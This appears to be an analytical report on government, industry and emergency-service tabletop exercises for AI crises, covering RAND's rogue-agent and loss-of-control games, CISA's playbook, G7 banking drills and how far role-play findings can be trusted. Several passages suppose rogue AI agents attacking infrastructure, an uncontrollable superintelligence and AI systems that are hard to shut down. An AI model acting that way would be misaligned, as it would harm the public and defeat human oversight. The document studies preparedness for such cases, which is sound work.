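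RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to begin once job losses reach a set level. This resembles the European officials' escalation thresholds, except that reaching the threshold would release money instead of leading to a meeting. The trigger would work best if it counted job losses from any cause. Otherwise, people who had lost their jobs could wait months for help while economists argued about whether AI or an ordinary recession was responsible.

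Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist government oversight and influence politics. RAND recommends playbooks for dealing with such companies, from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention. It also wants governments to try out shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care before a crisis leaves no time to debate them. Players found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster might cause unrest at home and slowing down might mean losing economic and political influence abroad.

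RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* examines how foreign governments could exploit that unrest. In seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, China runs a propaganda campaign that plays on Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.

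Attribution was harder here than in the Los Angeles attack in one respect, because several explanations could be true at once. A protest can be sincere even if a foreign government is promoting it. If officials treated all the protesters as China's agents, people would have another reason to distrust officials. Players thought the propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. This is plausible, but the games couldn't test it because they had no audience for the propaganda.

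The players, acting as the President's senior security advisers, also concluded that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems under attack. RAND mentions former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers among the players, but no state or local officials. A governor's staff might describe the gap differently. For instance, they might already have a federal contact who is helpful during hurricanes, and want to know only whether the same person handles attacks on data centres.

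### Exercises by other governments

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five possible futures for 2030 instead of playing roles in a crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes these futures, which range from a stall in AI progress to a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody can control. In two others, superintelligence is under human control, held either by competing powers or by a single one.

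The longer time frame led to different recommendations. RAND's players faced a crisis already under way and wanted better ways to respond. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. They also want limits on AI in areas such as nuclear missile launches, and safeguards to stop one company chief or political leader from using AI to seize power. If the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, they suggest that other governments lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. International cooperation is a natural concern for Canada, which can't decide the matter alone.

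The European officials wanted a threshold for declaring an emergency after harm had begun, while the Canadian report proposes thresholds that a developer would have to meet before building a system. A government may need both kinds, since a developer could ignore the Canadian thresholds or another country could refuse to adopt them. The Canadian recommendations are weaker evidence of officials' own views than RAND's lists, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on published research as well as the discussion, and they note that the report doesn't necessarily represent every participant's view.

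In November 2026 Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister, played the UK prime minister in a simulated AI or cyberattack disaster at Chatham House, a London think tank. People from different sectors considered what they would decide, which questions they would ask and what they would tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar plays British prime minister in ‘fun and interesting’ cyberattack simulation* (2026). Chatham House plans to publish a report, but no results are public yet. Unlike most analysts, Varadkar has led a real government through emergencies, but he would know less than a British minister about who can give orders to whom in the British government.

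NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 was much larger. About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member countries and five partners took part over seven days. Most joined from their own countries, while about 200 exercise leaders ran the event from Tallinn. In previous years teams had defended an imaginary ally, but this time they defended digital versions of their own countries against NATO hackers who played the enemy. Each national team included lawyers. A stream of alarming headlines and false information added to the pressure on the teams.

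An exercise of this kind can measure how well a team responds, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise can only say what they would do. Attackers disabled the simulated power grid of one of Ireland's two teams, and the team recovered it in 10 or 15 minutes. Yet The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes AI as "oddly peripheral" to the exercise. The alliance has the people and computers to test in detail how a country would respond to a rogue AI agent, but this exercise seems to have provided little evidence about that.

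CISA's exercises in the United States dealt with information-sharing between the government and companies. Asian governments appear to have published no comparable findings about their own officials. RAND's Korean Peninsula scenario and the Asian players in its economic games add some regional knowledge, but they can't show whether a ministry in Seoul or Jakarta would know whom to call.

### The problems that recur

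Participants in different exercises often ran into the same problems, but the biggest problem depended partly on the script. The table compares the two exercises that have the most detailed findings to RAND's other games.

| Problem | Rogue agents in Los Angeles | FlowGPT | Other RAND games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out who is responsible | Players couldn't choose a response without knowing | The script identified criminals from the start | Players couldn't separate protest from a foreign campaign in time |
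| Deciding when to escalate | Not among the main issues, after 26 deaths | Officials debated when a crisis had begun | Players considered when to escalate against states with AI-designed weapons |
| Depending on companies for information | Network owners and AI companies held much of it | The developer supplied the only risk assessment | Players had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI |
| Stopping the system | Nobody knew how to switch off selected machines | Influence over one company became much less useful | Players feared that powerful firms would resist oversight |

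The organisers had told the European officials who was attacking, so the officials did not need to ask. RAND's American players, faced with 26 deaths, had less reason to debate whether they were in a crisis. If a report doesn't mention an issue, that therefore doesn't mean the officials had solved it. A government planning its own exercise could use both scripts, or combine a slow rise in attacks with an unknown attacker, so that officials have to decide when to act before they know who is responsible.

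Governments' dependence on companies for information seems to be the finding least tied to a single scenario. It came up when the company wanted to play down a danger, when it wanted to advertise an achievement, and when it only owned the networks under attack. European officials and American analysts both noticed it. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also recommend expanding government expertise in AI and access to it, but they work for RAND too, so their agreement is less persuasive than the same conclusion from an unconnected organisation.

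The inability to stop an AI system has since become a subject of public dispute in Britain. In September 2026 the government rejected proposals for an emergency power to shut down autonomous AI models. A report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country cannot simply switch AI off. A spokesperson argued that blocking access to a model in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.

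This is a strong argument against expecting a national off switch to contain an open-weight model, and the officials in the FlowGPT exercise faced the same difficulty. It is a weaker argument against having any shutdown powers. RAND's players wanted to disconnect infected data centres and stop dangerous machines on American soil, and a government could do both without controlling what happens abroad. An exercise could help show how useful such a power would be. One group would have the legal authority to disconnect a data centre and another would not, and the organisers would compare how far each group could carry out its plans.

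### Disagreements that need a decision in advance

More facts would probably settle some of the disagreements in these exercises. Players who argued about whether China or a rogue agent had attacked Los Angeles needed better technical analysis, which a government can fund. More analysis would help less with a group that couldn't agree whether citizens should smash their neighbours' robots.

Such disputes appeared in most of the scenarios. Players differed over whether to race China or seek an understanding with it, and over whether to restrict useful AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. European officials had to decide whether to share intelligence with possible adversaries. Each option harms different people, so officials and technical advisers can explain the choices but have no special authority to make them.

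People sometimes agree quickly on AI policy. In a RAND Europe game about AI in health care, players had to choose strict, moderate or minimal rules for new tools, such as software that transcribes doctors' appointments. According to Military Times' *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025), they usually agreed within minutes. They had only three options and no emergency, and a mistaken rule about transcription would be much easier to reverse than a mobilisation against China or an order to destroy machines.

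Ministers could make some of the harder choices before a crisis, or at least decide who will make them. Suppose a government decides to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals with every country, including its rivals, but to keep the sources secret. Its officials could then prepare two versions of each warning, and the next exercise could test whether they send the right one. If ministers refuse to decide, the organisers should record that, because the officials on duty will then have to make the choice.

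## Exercises with companies, infrastructure operators and emergency services

Officials in the government exercises repeatedly needed information that companies held. CISA had begun to address this problem in 2024 with two exercises on how companies and agencies could share information about attacks on AI systems. Few AI exercises have led to a published plan, but these led to one within about seven months.

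### CISA's two exercises and their playbook

The first exercise, held at Microsoft in June 2024, used the scenario of the tampered email filter Spam-A-Less. CISA named 13 companies that took part, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not among the 13, but CISA also mentioned other technology firms without naming them. All 13 companies sell technology, and the infrastructure operators that buy it first took part in the second exercise.

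The clearest result of the first exercise, a four-hour session with 50 experts, was better knowledge of whom to call. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the programme, told Axios that it helped the agency work out whom to contact at a company after an incident involving AI, and helped companies do the same with the government. This information would be useful to a duty officer dealing with a chatbot that is leaking data, but it goes out of date whenever one of the contacts changes jobs.

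By September 2024 CISA had a draft playbook, which it tested at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco with a simulated incident in the financial sector. Scale AI says more than 90 experts from government and industry attended, including people from finance. CISA published the final version in January 2025, having aimed for the end of 2024.

In the playbook, CISA asks companies to voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, including weaknesses that no one has yet exploited. The checklist runs from first detection to technical analysis, according to *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion piece by Sam Kinch, a former Department of Homeland Security official. The maker of Spam-A-Less might first report when customers noticed the extra phishing emails, and later what its engineers found in the training data. CISA also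 explains what it may do with the reports it receives. The playbook includes guidance for the federal agencies responsible for particular sectors, as Cisco notes.

CISA says about 150 specialists shaped the playbook through the two exercises. The playbook's emphasis on who informs whom fits what Romans said he had learned from the first exercise. The influence of the second is much harder to trace. Cisco, which took part, believes that testing the draft made the playbook practical, but gives no example of a passage that changed. CISA's web page on the series offers the first scenario for download, but no draft playbook or after-action report. Comparing the draft with the final text would show what the people from finance had added.

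CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. In September 2025, its page on the exercise series still described the playbook as a future publication and listed only two exercises. Neither CISA nor the companies appear to have published a second edition, or an account of anyone using the first in a real incident. Companies may have used it without this becoming public, since reports of attacks are usually confidential.

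Kinch likes the checklist but doubts that the information will travel fast enough. He says reports from companies and local governments have often taken weeks or months to get through the Department of Homeland Security to other federal agencies such as the FBI. The Spam-A-Less story lasts 64 days, so a report that took two months would arrive near the end of it. He also recalls that after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, many firms feared that telling the government about an incident would lead to regulatory action against them or expose their data.

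Kinch, who now works for the security company Tanium, offers no data on the delays. A third exercise could collect some by having a company file a report using the checklist. The organisers would time how long the report took to reach an FBI analyst and note which facts had been lost. To test the companies' fears, the exercise could also include the company's own lawyer and give the lawyer a good reason to object.

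### Infrastructure operators and the Army's suppliers

MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that in October 2026 CISA was preparing to launch tabletop exercises for infrastructure operators on isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services. The exercises aren't specifically about AI. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, advised operators to identify their most important systems first, then the minimum level of service at which they could keep operating.

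A water company can answer those questions without knowing whether an AI agent, a criminal or a flood will cause the trouble. In RAND's exercise about rogue agents, players didn't know which waterworks was most at risk or how to take it offline safely, and the answers would help fill that gap. But a general recovery exercise can miss problems specific to AI. If someone had tampered with a filter's training data months ago, restoring the filter from last week's backup would restore the tampering too. An operator that relies on AI could add an inject in which the restored system misbehaves again.

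The US Army held a tabletop exercise to speed up the adoption of AI agents, according to its account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. The executives had to identify existing AI tools that could help.

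An exercise with that aim can't show whether the Army should rely on agents, and the people advising the Army worked for companies that sell them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the Army's cyber command, said that none of his 19 takeaways was a specific product. This suggests that the discussion wasn't only about selling products, although the Army hasn't said what the 19 takeaways were. The Army hopes to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Before then, it could run the same scenario again and add an event in which a defending agent cuts off a friendly network by mistake.

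### Fairfax County's emergency services

On 30 January 2025, police, fire and emergency-call staff worked through AI scenarios at the public safety operations centre of Fairfax County, Virginia. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that researches and campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, hosted the exercise and opened it with presentations on how AI was improving. The staff then discussed scenarios based on existing tools and on threats that AI safety experts expected within 6 to 12 months. Finally, federal, state, local and private-sector participants looked for ways to close the gaps.

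Reddish, the centre's director of external affairs and a certified firefighter, gives the fullest account in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025). The participants concluded that existing AI could disrupt emergency calls by strengthening cyberattacks on call centres, spreading false stories that turn the public against responders, and placing calls that operators can hardly tell from genuine ones. More capable systems might soon coordinate hoaxes on a scale that would overwhelm an agency.

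Reddish asks how a fire service should respond to a tenth report of a burning building after the previous nine turned out to be fake. If each report draws four vehicles and crews need half an hour to establish that there is no fire, the nine fakes take up 18 vehicle-hours. Sending fewer vehicles to the tenth call would save crews for other emergencies, but people inside may die if the fire is real. The operator can't rely on phoning back to check, because the hoaxer could have an AI system answer.

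He goes on to recommend five steps. The last column of the table suggests how a fire service could test each one.

| Problem | Recommended step | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice orders a crew to the far side of town | Call back before acting on an unusual order | Phone a station at three in the morning with such an order |
| Dozens of callers report the same nonexistent fire | Written rules on when to send crews and how many | Put one genuine call among the fakes |
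| False stories divide staff and the public | Trusted channels for informing personnel | Ask crews which of two conflicting messages they believe |
| AI helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon | Training with Mark 1 kits | See whether crews can find and use the kits |
| New AI tools create threats that staff haven't heard of | A routine for tracking threats and passing on warnings | Ask a night shift about last month's warning |

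The callback rule takes little effort and would also help against ordinary fraudsters. The Mark 1 kits contain antidotes to nerve agents and would not help against a virus. Reddish presents all five as advice to fire services in general, without saying which came from the participants. He acknowledges that the officials found ways to reduce only some of the risks.

A survey before the event found that 87 per cent of emergency responders were only slightly concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI disrupting their work. By the end, Reddish writes, the overwhelming majority of participants were significantly more concerned and believed that AI could disrupt emergency response within six months. He gives no figure for the second finding and doesn't say how many people answered either question. The opening presentations may have contributed as much to the change as the scenarios did, and an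 organisation that campaigns about AI risk wrote both. Surveying participants between the presentations and the scenarios would have helped separate their effects. It would also be useful to know how many fire stations had a callback rule three months later.

In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives took part in a war game in which China surrounds Taiwan with a large military exercise. An AI agent simulated cyberattacks on American ports, railways and utilities. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving US forces would deter China or make matters worse. Reporters had to leave before the lawmakers played, so their decisions aren't publicly known.

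The politicians and the responders both had to ration help, but the politicians were unsure of China's intentions, while the responders were unsure whether a particular caller was real. A federal plan to protect the ports wouldn't help a call-centre operator in Fairfax decide how to handle a call that might be fake. Players in RAND's games about propaganda and unrest thought local officials might meet an attack first and struggle to tell federal agencies. Federal agencies attended the Fairfax event, so it could have tested how a local warning reaches Washington, but neither Reddish nor the centre reports such a test.

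### What AI developers rehearse

The public knows less about exercises inside AI companies than about almost any others. The main source is still an October 2026 Axios report, reprinted by Ya Libnan, on executives planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Those executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress. The executives don't expect any regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

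A company could plan well for the political aftermath of an AI disaster without being able to handle the emergency. To rehearse the emergency, its staff would have to decide who may suspend a model on a Sunday, which customers would lose service, and who would warn the hospitals. The company could time each of those decisions, but planning for the aftermath involves guessing how voters and legislators will react, and nobody can check those guesses until a disaster happens.

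Retellings of the Axios report blur this difference. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares the planning with business continuity exercises, in which a firm practises keeping its services going. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* stays closer to the original, describing preparation for the public and political response. Both articles rely on Axios, so neither is independent evidence that the planning took place.

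OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it runs preparedness exercises, which could cover emergencies, politics or both. Outsiders can't check what the scenarios are, how often OpenAI runs the exercises, whether the people who can withdraw a model attend, or whether the company fixed what went wrong. Anthropic refused to comment, so it's unclear whether it holds exercises of this kind.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker might learn from a full report how long the company takes to notice an intrusion. But a developer could publish the date of each exercise, the roles that took part, and the number of overdue corrective actions without revealing any weakness. The developer could also let an outside observer confirm that the exercise took place. The best public evidence that OpenAI staff have practised with others comes from exercises that CISA and the Army ran.

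The companies' planning for Congress is reasonable, because legislators in a hurry can write bad laws and somebody should explain the technology to them beforehand. But the planners also have an interest in what they explain. According to Axios, they expect that slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could badly hurt a fragile economy. That may be true, but it is also an argument for leaving their companies alone. An opinion piece in The Progressive (2026), which argues that industry already has too much influence over AI rules, also wants legislation ready to pass when a crisis makes that possible. If companies and their critics both have bills ready, an exercise for legislators could compare them in the first week of an invented disaster and examine which parts of each would help anyone that week.

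### Banks and financial regulators

Financial authorities are used to rehearsing for crises together. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* describes a 2024 exercise in which British banks and regulators practised for an infrastructure failure so severe that the entire financial sector would have to shut down and restart. On 18 May 2026, finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G7 group of large economies simulated a cyberattack on all their jurisdictions at once. HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) says the exercise tested improvements that came out of earlier ones. It doesn't say what the improvements were or whether they worked, or mention AI as part of the attack.

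The G7 added AI five months later, when its finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and approved joint tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. Realtid's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* cites a Japanese finance ministry official who said governments would use the results to test their procedures and revise their crisis playbooks. Private banks may take part, depending on the scenario.

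LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, mentions two possible scenarios, one in which attackers use AI to strengthen a cyberattack and one in which they attack infrastructure connected with AI. The first would mainly test how quickly banks and regulators can respond. In the second, a bank might find that its fraud checks depend on a model it can no longer reach. It would then need help from a technology company over which a financial regulator may have little power, and an exercise without that company would leave out the most important conversation.

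Britain can supervise such companies through its Critical Third Parties Regime, which covers major suppliers to the financial system. But in April 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the government hadn't committed to bringing in large AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports the complaint and the Bank's work on AI, which includes simulating trading to see whether AI agents might all sell at once and deepen a market fall. These simulations cover only automated traders, so the Bank would still need an exercise with people to find out who would halt trading.

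A person familiar with the G7 talks compared the planned exercises to testing pilots in a flight simulator. A simulator responds to everything the pilot does, which a tabletop exercise with a fixed script cannot do. Pilots can also practise the same failure until they get it right. The G7 authorities have adopted a strategy of holding more frequent exercises, which would at least let them practise more than once.

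Figures from the International Monetary Fund suggest that those exercises should begin with an attack that precedes any public warning. In more than 70 per cent of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software vulnerability on or before the day it became public, compared with about 20 per cent in 2018. A playbook that begins with a published warning would therefore often start too late. In the first inject, a bank could notice strange transfers it cannot explain, then receive the warning an hour later. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that banks can no longer assume their defences will withstand AI-driven attacks. The Bank is working with them on recovery plans, and the shutdown and restart that British banks practised in 2024 would be a good starting point.

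### Whether anyone has to hold an exercise

No law or code of practice appears to require an AI developer to hold a crisis exercise. The closest rules are about general preparedness or giving information to governments. According to The Progressive, California requires companies to report AI catastrophes within fifteen days, which a company could do without ever having practised its response.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, including CISA's playbook. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The framework can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).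 Officials could use some of those days to update an exercise script with what the model can do.

Banks face stricter rules about resilience, but the authorities haven't required them to rehearse an AI crisis. The joint statement on frontier AI models from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury tells firms to be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly, but a note to the statement explains that it isn't meant to introduce new expectations. The European Union's DORA law sets requirements for the digital resilience of financial firms. Sweden's regulator examined 50 firms in 2026 and found that many fell short of those requirements, with weaknesses in their plans for crises and recovery, Realtid reports. An exercise is a good way to find such weaknesses, but a firm with no usable plan would do better to write one first.

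AI companies' safety frameworks are promises that the companies write and can revise themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", which an exercise could test. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, provides for regular risk reports and external review. A reviewer could usefully ask when the company last practised its incident procedures and what it changed as a result.

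A legal requirement to hold exercises would reach the companies least inclined to practise, and would give regulators a reason to ask for the results. It could also turn the exercises into a yearly formality that teaches participants nothing. To avoid this, a legislator could adopt the Covid-19 Inquiry's six-month deadline for an action plan. AI developers could give the full plan to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only which actions were overdue.

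## How far the findings can be trusted

A regulator who receives an AI developer's exercise report has to decide how much of it to believe. The benefits agency, for example, might report that its managers now know how to stop the chatbot and that it had no weekend procedure. It might also say that in a real leak two managers would each wait for the other to act, and that a written order giving one post the power to act will prevent this. A reader could reasonably accept that the procedure was missing and still doubt that the order will work.

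| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the session alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned something | The same questions before, straight after and months later, put also to people who didn't play | Participants' and facilitators' impressions |
| A gap exists | A check of the rota, contract or law, and a call to the office responsible | A group that didn't know of any plan |
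| People would act this way in reality | Decisions in real incidents, or a record of similar exercises that predicted them | Decisions that cost the players nothing |
| A proposed remedy works | Groups with and without the remedy, then a test in ordinary working conditions | Participants' belief that it would help |

A gap is usually the easiest of these findings to check. If the number on the duty rota belongs to someone who has left, one phone call can confirm it, even if few groups played and the scenario was far-fetched. RAND's lists of missing capabilities are useful for finding gaps to check. Claims about behaviour are much harder to check, because nobody in an exercise loses a job or a relative through a bad decision.

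### A finding that may be built in

The first issue Smith and colleagues report from their exercise about rogue AI agents is that players needed to know who had attacked Los Angeles. But the researchers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited players to discuss it, so it was predictable from the script that players would ask.

The same objection applies to other findings. Players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, but the scenario didn't include that information. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives, but the researchers had written agents that never communicated and had no known motives. At least three of the seven key issues are therefore requests for facts that the researchers held back. If the researchers had named the attacker but hidden the number of deaths, players might have asked for faster casualty counts.

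In RAND's defence, the more interesting part of the finding is that players concluded they couldn't easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The conflict between these responses isn't stated in the published summary of the scenario. Naming AI agents as the attackers also wouldn't have settled who owned the agents or whether the attack was an accident, which players wanted to know. Hiding the attacker is realistic, because victims of real cyberattacks often don't know at first who is responsible.

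This defence supports a narrower finding, that the choice of response depends on who the attacker is. It doesn't show that the government should fund faster attribution rather than, for example, backup systems for hospitals. To compare the two, researchers would have to see what players do once they know who attacked.

The organisers could recruit eight groups and randomly assign four of them to play the original version. The other four would hear one extra sentence in their first briefing: intelligence agencies are confident that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. Before any discussion, each player would privately choose a response from the same list, and the group would then decide as usual. Everyone would learn about the agents in the second turn, and the organisers would count how many groups had to reverse an earlier decision.

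If attribution matters as much as players thought, the uninformed groups should reverse more decisions, and fewer of them should ask for China's help immediately. If all the groups mainly protect networks and shut down dangerous machines, knowing the attacker would have made little difference. The people who code the notes shouldn't know which version a group played. The private choices are valuable because eight groups of twelve would provide only eight group decisions, but 96 individual answers not influenced by discussion. The organisers could also give extra groups a report that wrongly blames China with high confidence, since a fast but mistaken attribution could do more harm than a slow one.

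Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest giving players a quick analysis of the attack, running a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure, and holding sessions in which players criticise a finished playbook. They want to learn how such capabilities "might, or might not, help", but they don't mention assigning groups to versions at random. Without random assignment, any difference between versions could be due to which players were in each group.

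### What a handful of runs can support

With four runs, an issue can easily come up every time by luck, and researchers will pay attention to it when it does. If half of all comparable groups would raise a certain issue, the chance that four groups all raise it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 16.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit for how common an issue really is. Let *p* be the share of comparable groups that would raise it, and *n* the number of runs. If the groups are independent, the probability that all of them raise it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. A 95 per cent confidence interval normally allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The lower limit is therefore the value of *p* at which a unanimous result would have a probability of only 0.025:

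*p*ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/*n*)

For four runs, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/4), or about 40 per cent. The upper limit is 100 per cent, because every group raised the issue. The table applies the formula to four of RAND's series, assuming that every group in a series raised the same issue. RAND doesn't claim this for the larger series.

| RAND series | Runs | Lower limit if every run raised the issue |
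|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents in Los Angeles | 4 | 40% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 54% |
| Accidental release of an AI-designed virus | 10 | 69% |
| Loss-of-control games | 26 | 87% |

Raising the lower limit to 95 per cent would take 72 unanimous runs. A reader who cares only about the lower limit can replace 0.025 with 0.05, which gives 47 per cent for four runs and 89 per cent for 26.

When only some groups raise an issue, the share of all groups that would raise it is very uncertain. Players discussed the public's reaction in two of the four runs about rogue agents, so the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, which gives a range of 1 to 81 per cent. These ranges matter only if someone claims that officials in general share the concern.

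The formula assumes that the groups are independent and comparable, and RAND's groups didn't fully meet either condition. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and the options based on earlier runs, so what one group said could affect what the next group saw. Analysts made up most of the first three groups and none of the fourth. The researchers also picked out the issues after reading the notes, which makes unanimous results easier to find. If each group has a 50% chance of raising each of 20 topics, an average of 1.25 topics will come up in all four runs by luck.

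Even with ideal groups, the formula only estimates how often people raise an issue when they play this scenario. The researchers had invited players to discuss who was behind the attack, so even if the issue came up in all of a hundred runs, that would add little to the case for better attribution.

### Role-play as a forecast

Researchers can test whether players behave like real decision-makers only by using conflicts that have ended. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested role-play with disguised accounts of such conflicts.

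*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a role-play of a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Each group of five played two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. They read their own roles and a shared description of the dispute, then negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. Afterwards they picked the decision closest to their own from a short list. Most of the role-players were students. Other people read the same material and predicted the outcome without acting it out. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made predictions.

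Across six conflicts, the role-plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for people using unaided judgement. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green's (2005) *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict in their own research. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for these three and for five of the original conflicts.

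| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
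| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play forecast the outcomes of all eight conflicts more accurately than the game theorists did. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in 256. Yet a single role-play was wrong nearly four times in ten, and seven times in ten for the artists' protest. Green got accurate forecasts for seven of the eight conflicts by combining all the role-plays of each one, which is a good reason to run an exercise more than once.

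The critics were partly right about the choice of conflicts. Game theorists averaged 39 per cent accuracy on the three new conflicts and 26 per cent on the older five, but role-play was still well ahead at 63 per cent. Green also split the conflicts into those game theorists found easy and those they found hard. Role-play reduced their error rate by 49 per cent in the easy half and 45 per cent in the hard half, so hard cases don't explain its advantage.

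Another critic, Bolton, argued that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about a later review of the debate. If so, some of the accuracy comes from the person who writes the roles, and a less skilled designer might get worse results.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, thought the study's design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge because he had supplied the role-play results for four of the original six conflicts. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the critics, Green acknowledges that a replication by supporters of game theory would be valuable.

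Organisers can't apply the figure of 62 per cent to an AI exercise. Green's players chose from lists of three to six decisions, but officials in a new kind of crisis have no such list. When Green described some of the conflicts, such as the water dispute of 1975, he already knew how they had ended, so he could include the facts that turned out to matter. Organisers of an AI exercise can't know which facts will matter, because the crisis hasn't happened.

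His eight conflicts also brought opponents together, whereas in RAND's exercise everyone is on the same side and nobody plays China or the rogue agents. The closest match is a case from the 2002 study in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products, with no one playing the consumers. The role-plays matched the real decision 76 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for unaided judgement and 84 per cent for game theorists. Playing the roles seems to have helped, though this is only one case. Intelligence Rising has competing teams, so the evidence on role-play fits it better, although dice and the facilitator decide much of what happens.

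Organisers of AI exercises could test how often their own format predicts real decisions. They would disguise an AI incident that has already ended, exclude anyone who recognises it, and compare each group's decision with the one actually made. Ten or twenty incidents would give them a rough estimate.

### Experienced players and students

Armstrong (2001) advises in *Role Playing* that role-players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. But the students in the experiments did well without much similarity, which is encouraging for organisers who have to use analysts in place of ministers.

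However, Green provides very little direct evidence on the difference. Two of the 22 groups that played the nurses' dispute consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. They negotiated for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, while the other groups typically finished within an hour. When Green asked the two experienced groups what would have happened if they had continued, both chose the decision that the real nurses and managers had reached.

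Two groups are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that people can give the same final answer after behaving quite differently. An exercise that measured time to agreement might have shown students settling a dispute much faster than professionals would. This matters for AI exercises that use stand-ins to find out how quickly a government could act.

Matching students to roles made no visible difference either. For eight groups in the steel conflict, Green asked for natural leaders to play the chairman and for people good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. Five of these groups reached the same decision as the real parties, as did five of the nine groups whose roles were not assigned this way.

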